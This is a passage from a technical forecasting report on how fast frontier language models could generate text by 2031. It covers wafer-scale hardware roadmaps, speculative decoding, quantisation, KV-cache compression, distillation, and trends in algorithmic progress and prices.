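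Some of the CS-4's gain will be hard to repeat because it came from doubling the power per wafer. Each wafer now draws somewhat over 40 kilowatts, if the three wafers account for most of the rack's consumption. Doubling that every year for five years would bring it to about 1.4 megawatts, so future gains will have to come mainly from new chip designs, shorter delays and better software.

Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) describes a path to doubling output speed every year for the next several years. The company's next system, the CS-5, has a new wafer design and is planned for 2027. Cerebras aims for it to produce up to 10,000 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and up to 5,000 on models as large as Sol. The CS-6, which has no announced date, would stack DRAM on top of the wafer so that a model needs about a tenth as much equipment.

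The past pace was slower. The CS-4 arrived 29 months after the WSE-3, and at that interval the next two generations would arrive in early 2029 and mid-2031. The next table applies different rates to the speed of Sol on the CS-3.

| Path | Speed in December 2031 | Rise from 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the CS-4, then no further gain | 1,500 tokens per second | 2 times |
| Speed doubles again with the early 2029 generation | 3,000 | 4 times |
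| Speed doubles again in both 2029 and 2031 | 6,000 | 8 times |
| CS-5 reaches its target in 2027, then one more doubling | 10,000 | 13 times |
| Speed doubles every year from 750 | 24,000 | 32 times |
| CS-5 reaches its target in 2027, then speed doubles every year | 80,000 | 107 times |

Only the last path exceeds the 37,500 tokens per second that a fifty-fold rise in the fast tier requires. That speed allows 27 microseconds per token. A trillion-parameter model on 23 wafers would need 46 microseconds per token for the crossings between wafers alone, even with the CS-4's faster links. Cerebras would have to use fewer wafers, shorten the delay between them or produce several tokens in each forward pass.

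The CS-6 could reduce the number of wafers to two or three, but DRAM is slower than SRAM, so reading the weights could again take much of the time. Building the weights into the circuits avoids that problem, but Taalas's simulated speed on DeepSeek R1 is only a third of what the fast tier would need.

Gains of 4 to 13 times over today's fast tier look more likely than a gain of 50 times, because they require either the pace Cerebras has already achieved or one successful launch followed by a return to that pace. A speed of 2,700 tokens per second, fifty times the standard tier, is much closer. The CS-5 would exceed it in 2027 if it met its target for the largest models, and two doublings from today's 750 tokens per second would also exceed it. The service would also have to cost no more than $50 per million output tokens, the question's price limit.

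## Software methods that speed up decoding

Software can raise output speed by shortening each forward pass or by producing more than one token per pass. Extra tokens per pass are especially useful on the fastest machines, where fixed delays take up much of the time. For example, crossings between Cerebras wafers would take 46 microseconds per pass for a trillion-parameter model. If each pass produced 3.7 tokens, the crossings would take about 12 microseconds per token, compared with the 27 that a fifty-fold rise in the fast tier allows.

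Suppliers already use most of these methods, so 2026 speeds include much of their benefit. A forecast for 2031 can count only the remaining gains.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks the guesses of a small draft model, saves time because checking several tokens takes little longer than producing one while the machine has arithmetic capacity to spare. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the procedure:

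1. The draft model writes several tokens in order. The software records the probability *q* that the draft model gave to each one.
2. The large model runs once over the whole draft and calculates its own probability *p* for each token.
3. Starting from the left, the software accepts each token with probability *p*/*q*, or with certainty if *p* is larger than *q*.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement. Each candidate's chance is proportional to *p* − *q*, and candidates for which this is negative get no chance.
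5. If the whole draft passes, the same forward pass supplies one extra token.

Even a useless draft therefore yields one token per pass, as ordinary decoding does.

The method outputs each token with the same probability that the large model gives it. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time, and the software accepts three quarters of those proposals, so "yes" appears 60% of the time. The software replaces the rejected quarter, 20% of all cases, with "no", the only token that the draft model proposed too rarely. The draft model proposes "no" in another 20% of cases, so "no" appears 40% of the time. In general, if the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the token comes from an accepted draft with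 probability min(*p*, *q*) and from a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), which add up to *p*.

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that, as a shortcut, many systems draw the replacement for a rejected token directly from the large model's probabilities, which is only approximately correct. In the example, "yes" would then appear 72% of the time instead of 60%, so the output would lean towards the draft model.

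Even the exact method can change individual answers, because computers round numbers differently when they group calculations differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that this also happens without a draft model. In one chat dataset, the average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens depending only on the batch size. Answers were sometimes longer and sometimes shorter with speculative decoding, which suggests that the differences came from rounding and not from a loss of quality.

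### The speed formula

Leviathan and colleagues derive the speedup from three numbers: α, the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token; γ, the number of tokens in the draft; and *c*, the time of one draft-model pass divided by the time of one large-model pass.

> speed gain = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γ*c*))

The expected number of tokens per round is 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ, which equals (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α). A round takes as long as one large-model pass plus γ draft passes, or 1 + γ*c*. These formulas assume that every token has the same chance of acceptance and that checking the draft adds no time.

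With 80% acceptance, five drafted tokens and a draft model ten times as fast as the large one, a round yields 3.69 tokens and takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, so decoding is 2.46 times as fast. Epoch AI uses a version that leaves out the extra token from step 5, which gives 3.36 tokens per round and a speedup of 2.24 times. A speedup of about 2.2 times is therefore the more cautious estimate.

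| Change to the example | Speed gain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.46 times |
| Six drafted tokens, the best length | 2.47 times |
| Drafting takes no time | 3.69 times |
| 90% acceptance, five drafted tokens | 3.12 times |
| 90% acceptance, ten drafted tokens | 3.43 times |

In speculative decoding, longer drafts help little unless the acceptance rate, α, also rises, because the model discards every drafted token after the first one it rejects. If drafting took no time and drafts could be arbitrarily long, the speedup would be 1/(1 − α), so a fifty-fold rise from this method alone would require 98% acceptance. Epoch AI measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models.

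Draft models ten times as fast as the main model are also harder to find than parameter counts suggest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 1-billion-parameter draft model took about an eighth as long per pass as a 70-billion-parameter model. A 0.6-billion-parameter draft model took more than a third as long as an 8-billion-parameter model, despite being about a thirteenth of its size. The smaller pair gained less speed, even though its acceptance rate was higher.

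### Better drafts and built-in prediction

Leviathan and colleagues made T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, two to three times as fast. Later methods replaced the separate draft model with a small add-on that uses the large model's internal results. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports a test in which one of these methods, EAGLE, made the open model Vicuna-33B 2.81 times as fast.

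Developers can also train the add-on together with the model, a design called multi-token prediction. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the newer Qwen3.8 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 all have one. Users of these models don't need to find or train a draft model.

EAGLE writes its draft one token at a time, so long drafts take longer. A newer method, DFlash, writes the whole draft in one pass, but it guesses each token independently of the others. In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem", which a parallel drafter may combine into "of problem". Their method, DSpark, keeps the parallel pass and adds a very small sequential step that adjusts each token to the one before it. With the open model Qwen3-8B, it produced 6.2 tokens per pass on school mathematics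 but only 3.2 on difficult chat questions, so the measured gain depends heavily on the test prompts.

*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) removed most of the drafting time by putting the draft model on its own chip. While the large model checks one draft, the draft model prepares new ones for the most likely results of the current check. If one of them matches the actual result, the next check can start immediately. With Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s and the draft model on a fifth H100, the method generated a single stream of text up to five times as fast as ordinary decoding. On average, it was 30% faster than the best existing speculative methods.

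Published results make progress look faster than it has been. Zhou and colleagues compared the published speedups of four methods on a mathematics test, where the largest and smallest differed by 4.6 times ordinary decoding speed. The difference fell to 2.8 when they ran the released versions on the same software, and to 1.5 when they also trained all four on the same data. Under these conditions, the newer methods made single-stream decoding with Qwen3-8B about 3.0 to 3.3 times as fast. Methods in 2022 made decoding two to three times as fast, so this is an improvement of roughly 7% a year, although the models and tests differ.

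### What happens when many users share a machine

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity, which large batches use up, so the gain usually shrinks as more users share a machine. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested this with a coding agent, and Liu and colleagues tested it with vLLM, software that many suppliers use to serve models.

| Test | Method and model | Gain for one stream | Gain in a large batch |
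|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 times | 1.21 times with 128 streams |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | EAGLE, Llama 3 70B | 1.96 times | 1.72 times with 32 streams |
| AgentSpec, coding agent | EAGLE-3, Qwen3-8B | over 2.5 times | slower than ordinary decoding above 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues, mixed tasks | DSpark, Qwen3-8B | 2.96 times | 1.71 times with 64 streams |

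The last row comes from checking at most 8 tokens per stream in each pass. When Zhou and colleagues doubled that limit in a similar test, several methods gained almost nothing with 64 streams, and some were slightly slower than ordinary decoding. There are exceptions. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculative decoding in large batches than in small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. With very long texts, reading the KV cache can also leave the arithmetic units idle, even in a large batch.

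DeepSeek's own service originally drafted only one token at a time for its V4 models, because longer fixed drafts reduced total throughput under heavy load. DSpark varies the length instead. For each drafted token, it estimates the chance that the large model will accept that token and all those before it. The scheduler then ranks all users' drafted tokens and checks only as many as raise the machine's expected total output. That is about four to six tokens per user under moderate load and fewer under heavy load.

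Cheng and colleagues measured the result on live traffic and found that, at equal total throughput, users received text 60% to 85% faster on the smaller V4-Flash and 57% to 78% faster on V4-Pro. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test on one stream, because the comparison service already used speculative decoding and the gain did not come from serving fewer people.

OpenAI also uses a draft model. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model and raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. The model's standard speed therefore probably already reflects speculative decoding.

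Liu and colleagues estimated how much faster decoding could get with a perfect predictor, which would always choose the better of two drafting methods and submit only tokens that the large model was going to accept. Llama 3.1 8B would then run at up to 4.9 times its ordinary speed, and up to 2.2 times as fast as with the best fixed method. No real predictor will be perfect, so a doubling looks optimistic. A further gain of 1.3 times, which Kumar and colleagues have already shown for single streams, looks safe for services that have not adopted such methods. New drafting methods could exceed the perfect predictor's speed, which is a ceiling only for the two methods that Liu and colleagues combined.

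### Quantisation

Most models began with 16 bits per weight, and quantisation has brought many services down to 8 or 4.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software stores a scaling factor for each group of weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a scale of 0.1 lets whole numbers from −7 to 7 cover the range, and a weight of 0.33 becomes 3 × 0.1, or 0.30. If the same group contained one weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0 and the 0.33 would be rounded to zero. Smaller groups limit this damage but require more scales. DeepSeek uses one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers in its 4-bit KV cache, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

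Gschwind's article *AI* describes two ways to quantise a model. Developers can round a finished model's weights, which is quick but can reduce accuracy, especially with very few bits. Or they can simulate the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate for it. Gschwind says that GPTQ, a careful rounding method, reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

DeepSeek trained its latest small model to tolerate a 4-bit cache, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports only a marginal loss of quality. DeepSeek kept the part of the cache that holds the most recent text at 8 bits, because that part is more sensitive to rounding. The Silicon Llama, with its 3-bit and 6-bit weights, lost some quality. These cases suggest that 8 bits is safe, 4 bits usually works if the developer prepares for it, and fewer bits are still risky.

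Quantisation raises output speed by much less than it reduces the amount of data. Epoch AI's model of inference gives the following results for Llama 3 70B on H100s, with the numbers of chips and users chosen to balance speed against cost.

| Bits per weight | Output speed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 tokens per second | $0.70 |
| 8 | 99 tokens per second | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 tokens per second | $0.23 |

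Reducing the weights to a quarter of their size raised speed by only 47% but cut cost by two thirds. Each halving of the bits per weight raised speed by 19% to 23%, slightly less than the 26% that the cube-root rule predicts.

Going from 4 bits to 2 would continue this pattern. Including the scaling factors, weights would shrink from 4.5 bits to 2.5 each, a factor of 1.8. A service that spends nearly all its time reading weights would run up to 1.8 times as fast, but one near its top speed would gain only about 22%.

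### Attention and the KV cache

To write a token, a model compares it with earlier text through attention. Each layer has many attention heads that make this comparison in parallel. They use two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key that helps the model find relevant text and a value that carries the token's content. The KV cache holds these lists. Developers have found several ways to shrink the cache or read less of it.

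| Form of attention | How it saves data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | several heads share one set of keys and values | Mistral Large 2, 360 kilobytes per token instead of 4,300 |
| Latent | the cache stores a short summary in place of full keys and values | DeepSeek-V3, 60 kilobytes per token |
| Sliding-window | a layer looks only at the most recent tokens | some layers of gpt-oss |
| Sparse | a quick search picks the most relevant entries and the model reads only those | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 512 entries per search |

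DeepSeek V4.1 Flash combines several of these ideas. It compresses the cache, lets groups of layers share one copy and stores most of the numbers in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. At 100,000 tokens, that is 89 megabytes, compared with 36 gigabytes for Mistral Large 2. Lengthening the text from 4,000 to 1 million tokens raises the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter.

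DeepSeek reports that its new model performs better overall than its predecessor, so the smaller cache has not obviously reduced quality. But the new model is also larger and had different training data, so the comparison cannot show how much compressing the cache reduced quality. The new model still trails the biggest models on science tasks that need expert knowledge.

A smaller cache mainly lets a machine serve more people. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and Mistral Large 2's weights take up 244. The rest holds 11 streams of 100,000 tokens each. If the model had a cache as small as DeepSeek's, more than 4,000 streams would fit, although the machine would reach the limit of its arithmetic speed long before that.

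A single stream gains much less. According to Davies and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, eliminating the time spent reading the cache would make the stream at most 1.3 times as fast on 8 chips and 1.1 times as fast on 128. At the 10,000 tokens in the forecast question, the stream would gain almost nothing.

Many open models already use these methods. Epoch AI reports that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. Closed models seem to differ more. In Epoch AI's timings, the wait before the first token grew almost in proportion to prompt length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but faster than that for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may therefore have more to gain from these methods, although the timings measure prompt processing rather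 than output speed.

### Fused kernels and separate machines

A forward pass consists of hundreds of kernels, and each usually writes its results to memory for the next one to read. Engineers can fuse several kernels into one, which avoids these intermediate writes and reads and saves the time spent starting each extra kernel. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one fused kernel replaced four and halved the data moved in that part of the calculation. The model's simplest attention layers now need 11 kernels each during decoding.

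Even 11 kernels per layer would limit a very fast service. If all 40 layers ran that many and each kernel took 4 microseconds to start, as in Erdil's model, starting them would take 1.8 milliseconds per pass, limiting the model to about 570 passes per second. Suppliers reduce this delay with CUDA graphs, which record the whole sequence of kernels once and replay it. Further fusing could reduce it again.

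The H100 that used only 27% of its memory bandwidth on a single stream would run that stream 3.7 times as fast if software removed every delay, which is the upper limit for this kind of work. This figure comes from small models. Larger models spend a greater share of each pass reading weights, so removing delays speeds them up less unless a supplier spreads them over many chips.

OpenAI's recent work shows that suppliers currently want better kernels mainly to lower the cost of serving. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels, and together with other kernel improvements this cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI says its main aim is to serve more tokens with the same hardware while keeping the speed that users expect. A 20% cut in cost lets the same budget produce 25% more tokens, but users don't necessarily receive them faster.

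Suppliers can also process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another. When one machine does both, a long new prompt can stall the answers already being generated, because both tasks use the same arithmetic units. Separating the tasks prevents these stalls and lets the supplier tune each group of machines for its own task. This makes output speed steadier and raises the average on a busy service, but it doesn't speed up an answer that already has a machine to itself.

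The supplier then has to move each KV cache from one machine to the other, so a smaller cache also shortens the initial wait. Over a network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second, the 36-gigabyte cache of Mistral Large 2 would take 0.7 seconds to move, and DeepSeek's 89-megabyte cache would take about 2 milliseconds.

### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model starts with a block of blank positions and fills in many of them on each pass until the block is complete, rather than writing from left to right. During training, it learns to restore words that the developer has hidden. Its output speed depends on how many passes each block needs.

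A model that completes a block of 32 tokens in 8 passes produces 4 tokens per pass, hardly more than the 3.7 in the speculative decoding example. To be much faster, it has to fill in more positions at once, but then it makes the "of problem" error because it chooses words without knowing their neighbours. More passes let it correct such errors but take more time.

Tests of drafting methods show that parallel guesses get worse later in a draft. In Cheng and colleagues' chat tests, the large model accepted 72% of the first tokens from DFlash, which guesses in parallel, but only 63% of the seventh tokens in drafts that were correct up to that point. For EAGLE-3, which writes tokens in order, acceptance rose from 53% to 74% between the same positions. These are small drafting networks, so a full diffusion model that revises its text should do better, but it also has to keep its parallel guesses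 accurate.

Diffusion also uses more arithmetic than ordinary decoding. In the example, the machine processes 32 positions eight times to produce 32 tokens, which takes eight times as many calculations. When a machine serves a single stream, it can use spare capacity for this, but a machine already running at full capacity would lose total throughput.

Diffusion models are already on sale. One of them, Inception's Mercury 2.5, was about 18 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on the November 2026 leaderboard. It has no Intelligence Index score there, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from generating text in parallel and how much from Mercury being a smaller or weaker model. Until a diffusion model matches Astra's scores, it is better to treat diffusion as a possible source of a large jump in speed than as part of the trend.

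Users may also get part of the benefit of diffusion-style generation through drafting. DFlash is a diffusion-style drafter that Xiaomi uses in the UltraSpeed mode of its MiMo-V2.5-Pro model. The large model still checks every token, so quality does not depend on the drafter's parallel guesses.

### Why the gains do not multiply

The most serious error would be to multiply today's speeds by gains that researchers measured against ordinary decoding. A forecaster who multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's current speed by Kumar and colleagues' fivefold gain would count the speedup from its existing draft model twice.

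Multiplying the speedups from two methods also overstates the gain when both shorten the same part of a forward pass. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds, half for reading weights and half for fixed delays. Moving from Blackwell to Rubin, with 2.75 times the bandwidth, would make it 1.47 times as fast. Halving the size of the weights would make it 1.33 times as fast. The product is 1.96, but both changes together would make the pass only 1.69 times as fast, because neither shortens the fixed delays.

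Other methods use the same spare arithmetic capacity. An H100 can serve roughly 300 streams before arithmetic becomes the limit. Checking five drafted tokens per stream lowers that number to about 50, and also shrinking the weights from 16 bits to 4, while keeping the arithmetic at 16, lowers it to about 13. Capacity that a supplier uses to speed up each stream can't also be used to serve more streams.

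| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it raises | Further rise in output speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic speculative decoding and multi-token prediction | already used | both, but less in large batches | none, already included |
| Better drafts and scheduling | partly used | both | about 1.3 times, at most 2.2 with current methods |
| 8-bit and 4-bit weights | already used in many services | both | little |
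| 2-bit weights | still available, quality uncertain | both | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
| Smaller KV caches and sparse attention | already used in many open models | mainly total throughput | up to 1.3 times at 128,000 tokens, almost none at 10,000 |
| Fused kernels and shorter software delays | partly used | both | up to 3.7 times for small models, less for large ones |
| Separate machines for reading and writing | already used by some suppliers | both on busy services | steadier speed, no higher peak |
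| Text diffusion | on sale, not yet shown at Astra's quality | output speed | unknown |

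## Smaller models of equal quality and falling prices

Better serving software speeds up a model without changing what it can do. A supplier can also increase speed by replacing the model with a smaller one that reaches the same test scores, which the forecast question allows. Near a machine's top speed, output speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size runs twice as fast.

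Researchers have measured how quickly the training compute, parameters and dollars needed to reach a given test score have fallen. All three trends are faster than the rise in output speed that they make possible.

### How a smaller model can match a larger one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the student learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible token. The training software adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many positions:

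> loss = −Σ *t*(*x*) ln *s*(*x*)

Here *t*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *s*(*x*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose a text begins "The cat slept on the", the next word is "sofa", and only three words are possible.

| | sofa | bed | piano | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
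| Teacher | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.75, the minimum |
| Student A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Student B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.69 | 1.11 |

Ordinary training gives the two students the same score, because both assign "sofa" a probability of 50%. Distillation gives student B a worse score because it rates "piano" above "bed". A student trained by distillation therefore learns something about every plausible word from a single position in the text.

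A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on text the teacher writes. For example, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that once a leading model writes good chains of reasoning, developers can train smaller, cheaper models to imitate them.

Developers can also train a small model on far more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, while writing a token takes about two per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes as much computation to train as one with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, but the smaller model needs only a tenth of the arithmetic for each token it writes.

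With the same training compute, the smaller model would usually be somewhat worse, so the developer has to train it for even longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting the compute for running a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Under the square-root rule, that tenfold cut would make output about 3.2 times as fast. The investment firm a16z lists longer training among the main reasons small models have improved.

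Mixture-of-experts models reduce the number of active parameters rather than the total. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) notes that this cuts the arithmetic for each token 18-fold in DeepSeek-V3. Speed rises by much less. In Erdil's full model of inference, DeepSeek-V3 runs only about 3.5 times as fast as the square-root rule predicts for a dense model of the same total size.

Better data and training methods help models of any size. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found large differences in efficiency even between models from the same developer. After they adjusted for release date, models at the 90th percentile turned training compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A developer that learned to repeat its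 best results would make a large gain. But some easy improvements have already been made, and Tadepalli mentions two: removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

### Training compute for a given score

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for a given result, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, they found that the compute needed for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, halved every 8.4 months at equal performance (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

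This saving carries over only partly to the finished model. Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If a developer shrinks both in proportion, cutting training compute by a factor of 2.7 makes the model only 1.6 times smaller. Over five years, training compute would fall 141-fold, the model would become about 12 times smaller, and output would be about 3.4 times as fast.

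Later work challenges the estimate as both too high and too low. Gundlach and others rebuilt older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the compute of leading models. Tadepalli reports that their analysis accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. If most of the past gain appears only in large training runs, the small models that run fast have benefited less than the headline rate implies.

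*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports a rate closer to the original one. Mertens and colleagues compared models of equal training compute from different periods and estimated that techniques shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between the earliest and latest groups, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year measured between the periods' midpoints. The training compute that major developers needed for a modest score on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro (15%, adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold in about two years. The fall was 8,000-fold when the study included small developers, and a result that depends so much on the sample is a weak basis for a forecast.

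*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* uses the most direct method and gets the highest rates. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it finds the model that reached that score with the least training compute at each date between 2023 and 2025, then fits a line to those amounts of compute. The median fall in the compute needed was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was close to 60-fold.

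Estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter argued that this spread made the method unreliable, and that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. When the author removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold but the weighted average fell to 44-fold.

A larger problem for forecasting output speed is that the later models include reasoning models, which reach a given score with less training because they write more tokens for each answer. Part of the 16-fold saving in training therefore comes from making users wait longer for answers.

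### The densing law and its limits

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures model size more directly. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. If density doubles, a developer can reach the same performance with half the parameters.

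The researchers fitted a trend to the densest models among 29 open base models, which are models that have had only general training. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises the result as a doubling of density about every 3.3 months. Later discussions often use a doubling time of 3.5 months, which means density grows almost 11-fold a year.

That rate cannot last for five years. It would shrink models of equal quality by a factor of 145,000, so a 2031 model with about 7 million parameters would match a trillion-parameter model from 2026. OpenAI's smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, had 124 million. Researchers also cannot yet measure a model's absolute capability, according to the original paper, so density depends on the chosen reference model and benchmarks.

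*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked whether the law holds for factual knowledge. It tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on facts of varying obscurity and estimated how accuracy depends on size and release date. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would have gained 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

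According to the study, density has risen on reasoning tests because newer models use their parameters more efficiently for language and procedures, but storing a fact takes as many parameters as before. If so, a small model in 2031 could reason as well as GPT-6 Astra but store far fewer facts.

It might still meet the forecast question's criteria, because computer work in a terminal, business workflows and reasoning over supplied documents probably depend more on procedure than on stored facts. In ordinary use, it would have to look up facts that Astra can give without searching, and the user would wait for each search. Output speed in tokens per second does not include this waiting time.

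### Prices at fixed quality

At equal quality, prices fall faster than model size does on any plausible estimate. For each score threshold on six tests, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached it. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

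The steepest trend is based on only four models over seven months. The cheapest way to match GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December, a fall of about 60-fold. The fitted line gives an annual rate of about 900-fold. Even the median rate of 50-fold a year becomes absurd if extended for five years. Prices would fall 312-million-fold, and a million tokens that cost $50 today would cost less than a thousandth of a cent.

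The choice of thresholds also makes the price falls steeper. Epoch AI started each trend when a new model beat all earlier ones on a test. A model that has just set a record has no rival at its level, so its supplier can charge a high price, and part of the later fall comes from losing that advantage. The same problem affects the trends in training compute. Grok 3 was the first model at one level of the Intelligence Index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week of technical progress in the industry.

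In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that costs typically fall very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It noted that its earlier study had left out reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models for the tests.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reached the same range with a better measure. It multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a whole test by their price, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. It estimated how fast this cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with equal scores. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The figures below are the factors by which the cost fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

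| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The study uses open-weight models to isolate technical progress. Any company can run them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. Prices for all models fell 1.2 times as fast as open-weight prices on the science test and 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics test, and the study attributes this difference to shrinking profit margins. An earlier analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, also found that prices of openly licensed models fell less, and more evenly across quality levels.

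The final step removes hardware progress of about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves about 3-fold a year for algorithms. The last column divides by 1.43 instead of 1.3, because it treats a 30% gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 would give about 3.6, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 1.49 would give 3.1. The rounded figure of three is therefore still reasonable, although its confidence intervals are much wider than these corrections.

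Prices also fell much faster at some quality levels than at others. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. GPT-6 Astra's scores are near the top in 2026 but probably will not be by 2031. Savings are therefore likely to be rapid at first and slower later, so applying the first year's rate to all five years would probably overstate them.

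Tadepalli combined the science result from *The Price of Progress* with three estimates from training, including those of Ho and colleagues. He gave the price-based figure half the weight because it is the only one that concerns running models. The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The price and training compute estimates agree partly by coincidence, because they measure different savings.

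Du disagrees about the role of hardware. His paper, based on 62 price records between 2020 and 2026, attributes all of the fall in cost to software and model design and none to better graphics chips. Prices in the paper also fall much more slowly, halving every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. But Du sorted models into these groups partly by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough leaves its group, and the measured trend is flatter than the real one. The samples are also small, and the fitted trend for cheap models explains only 19% of the variation in their prices. The finding on hardware is too weak to outweigh direct measurements of better chips.

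### Why a price fall is not a speed rise

A supplier can cut its price without making anything faster.

| What changes | Price | Output speed |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepts a lower profit | falls | stays the same |
| The supplier puts more streams in each batch | falls | falls |
| The same chips become cheaper | falls | stays the same |
| The model needs fewer tokens for a task | falls per task | stays the same, but the answer arrives sooner |
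| The supplier switches to a smaller model | falls | rises, usually by less than the price falls |

Profit margins can account for large price changes. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model priced at $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than the cost of running them. The comparison is suggestive, but outsiders do not know what o1 cost to run. Du also finds that the trend in prices changed in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek began a price war. Such competition can lower prices within a month without making a forward pass any faster.

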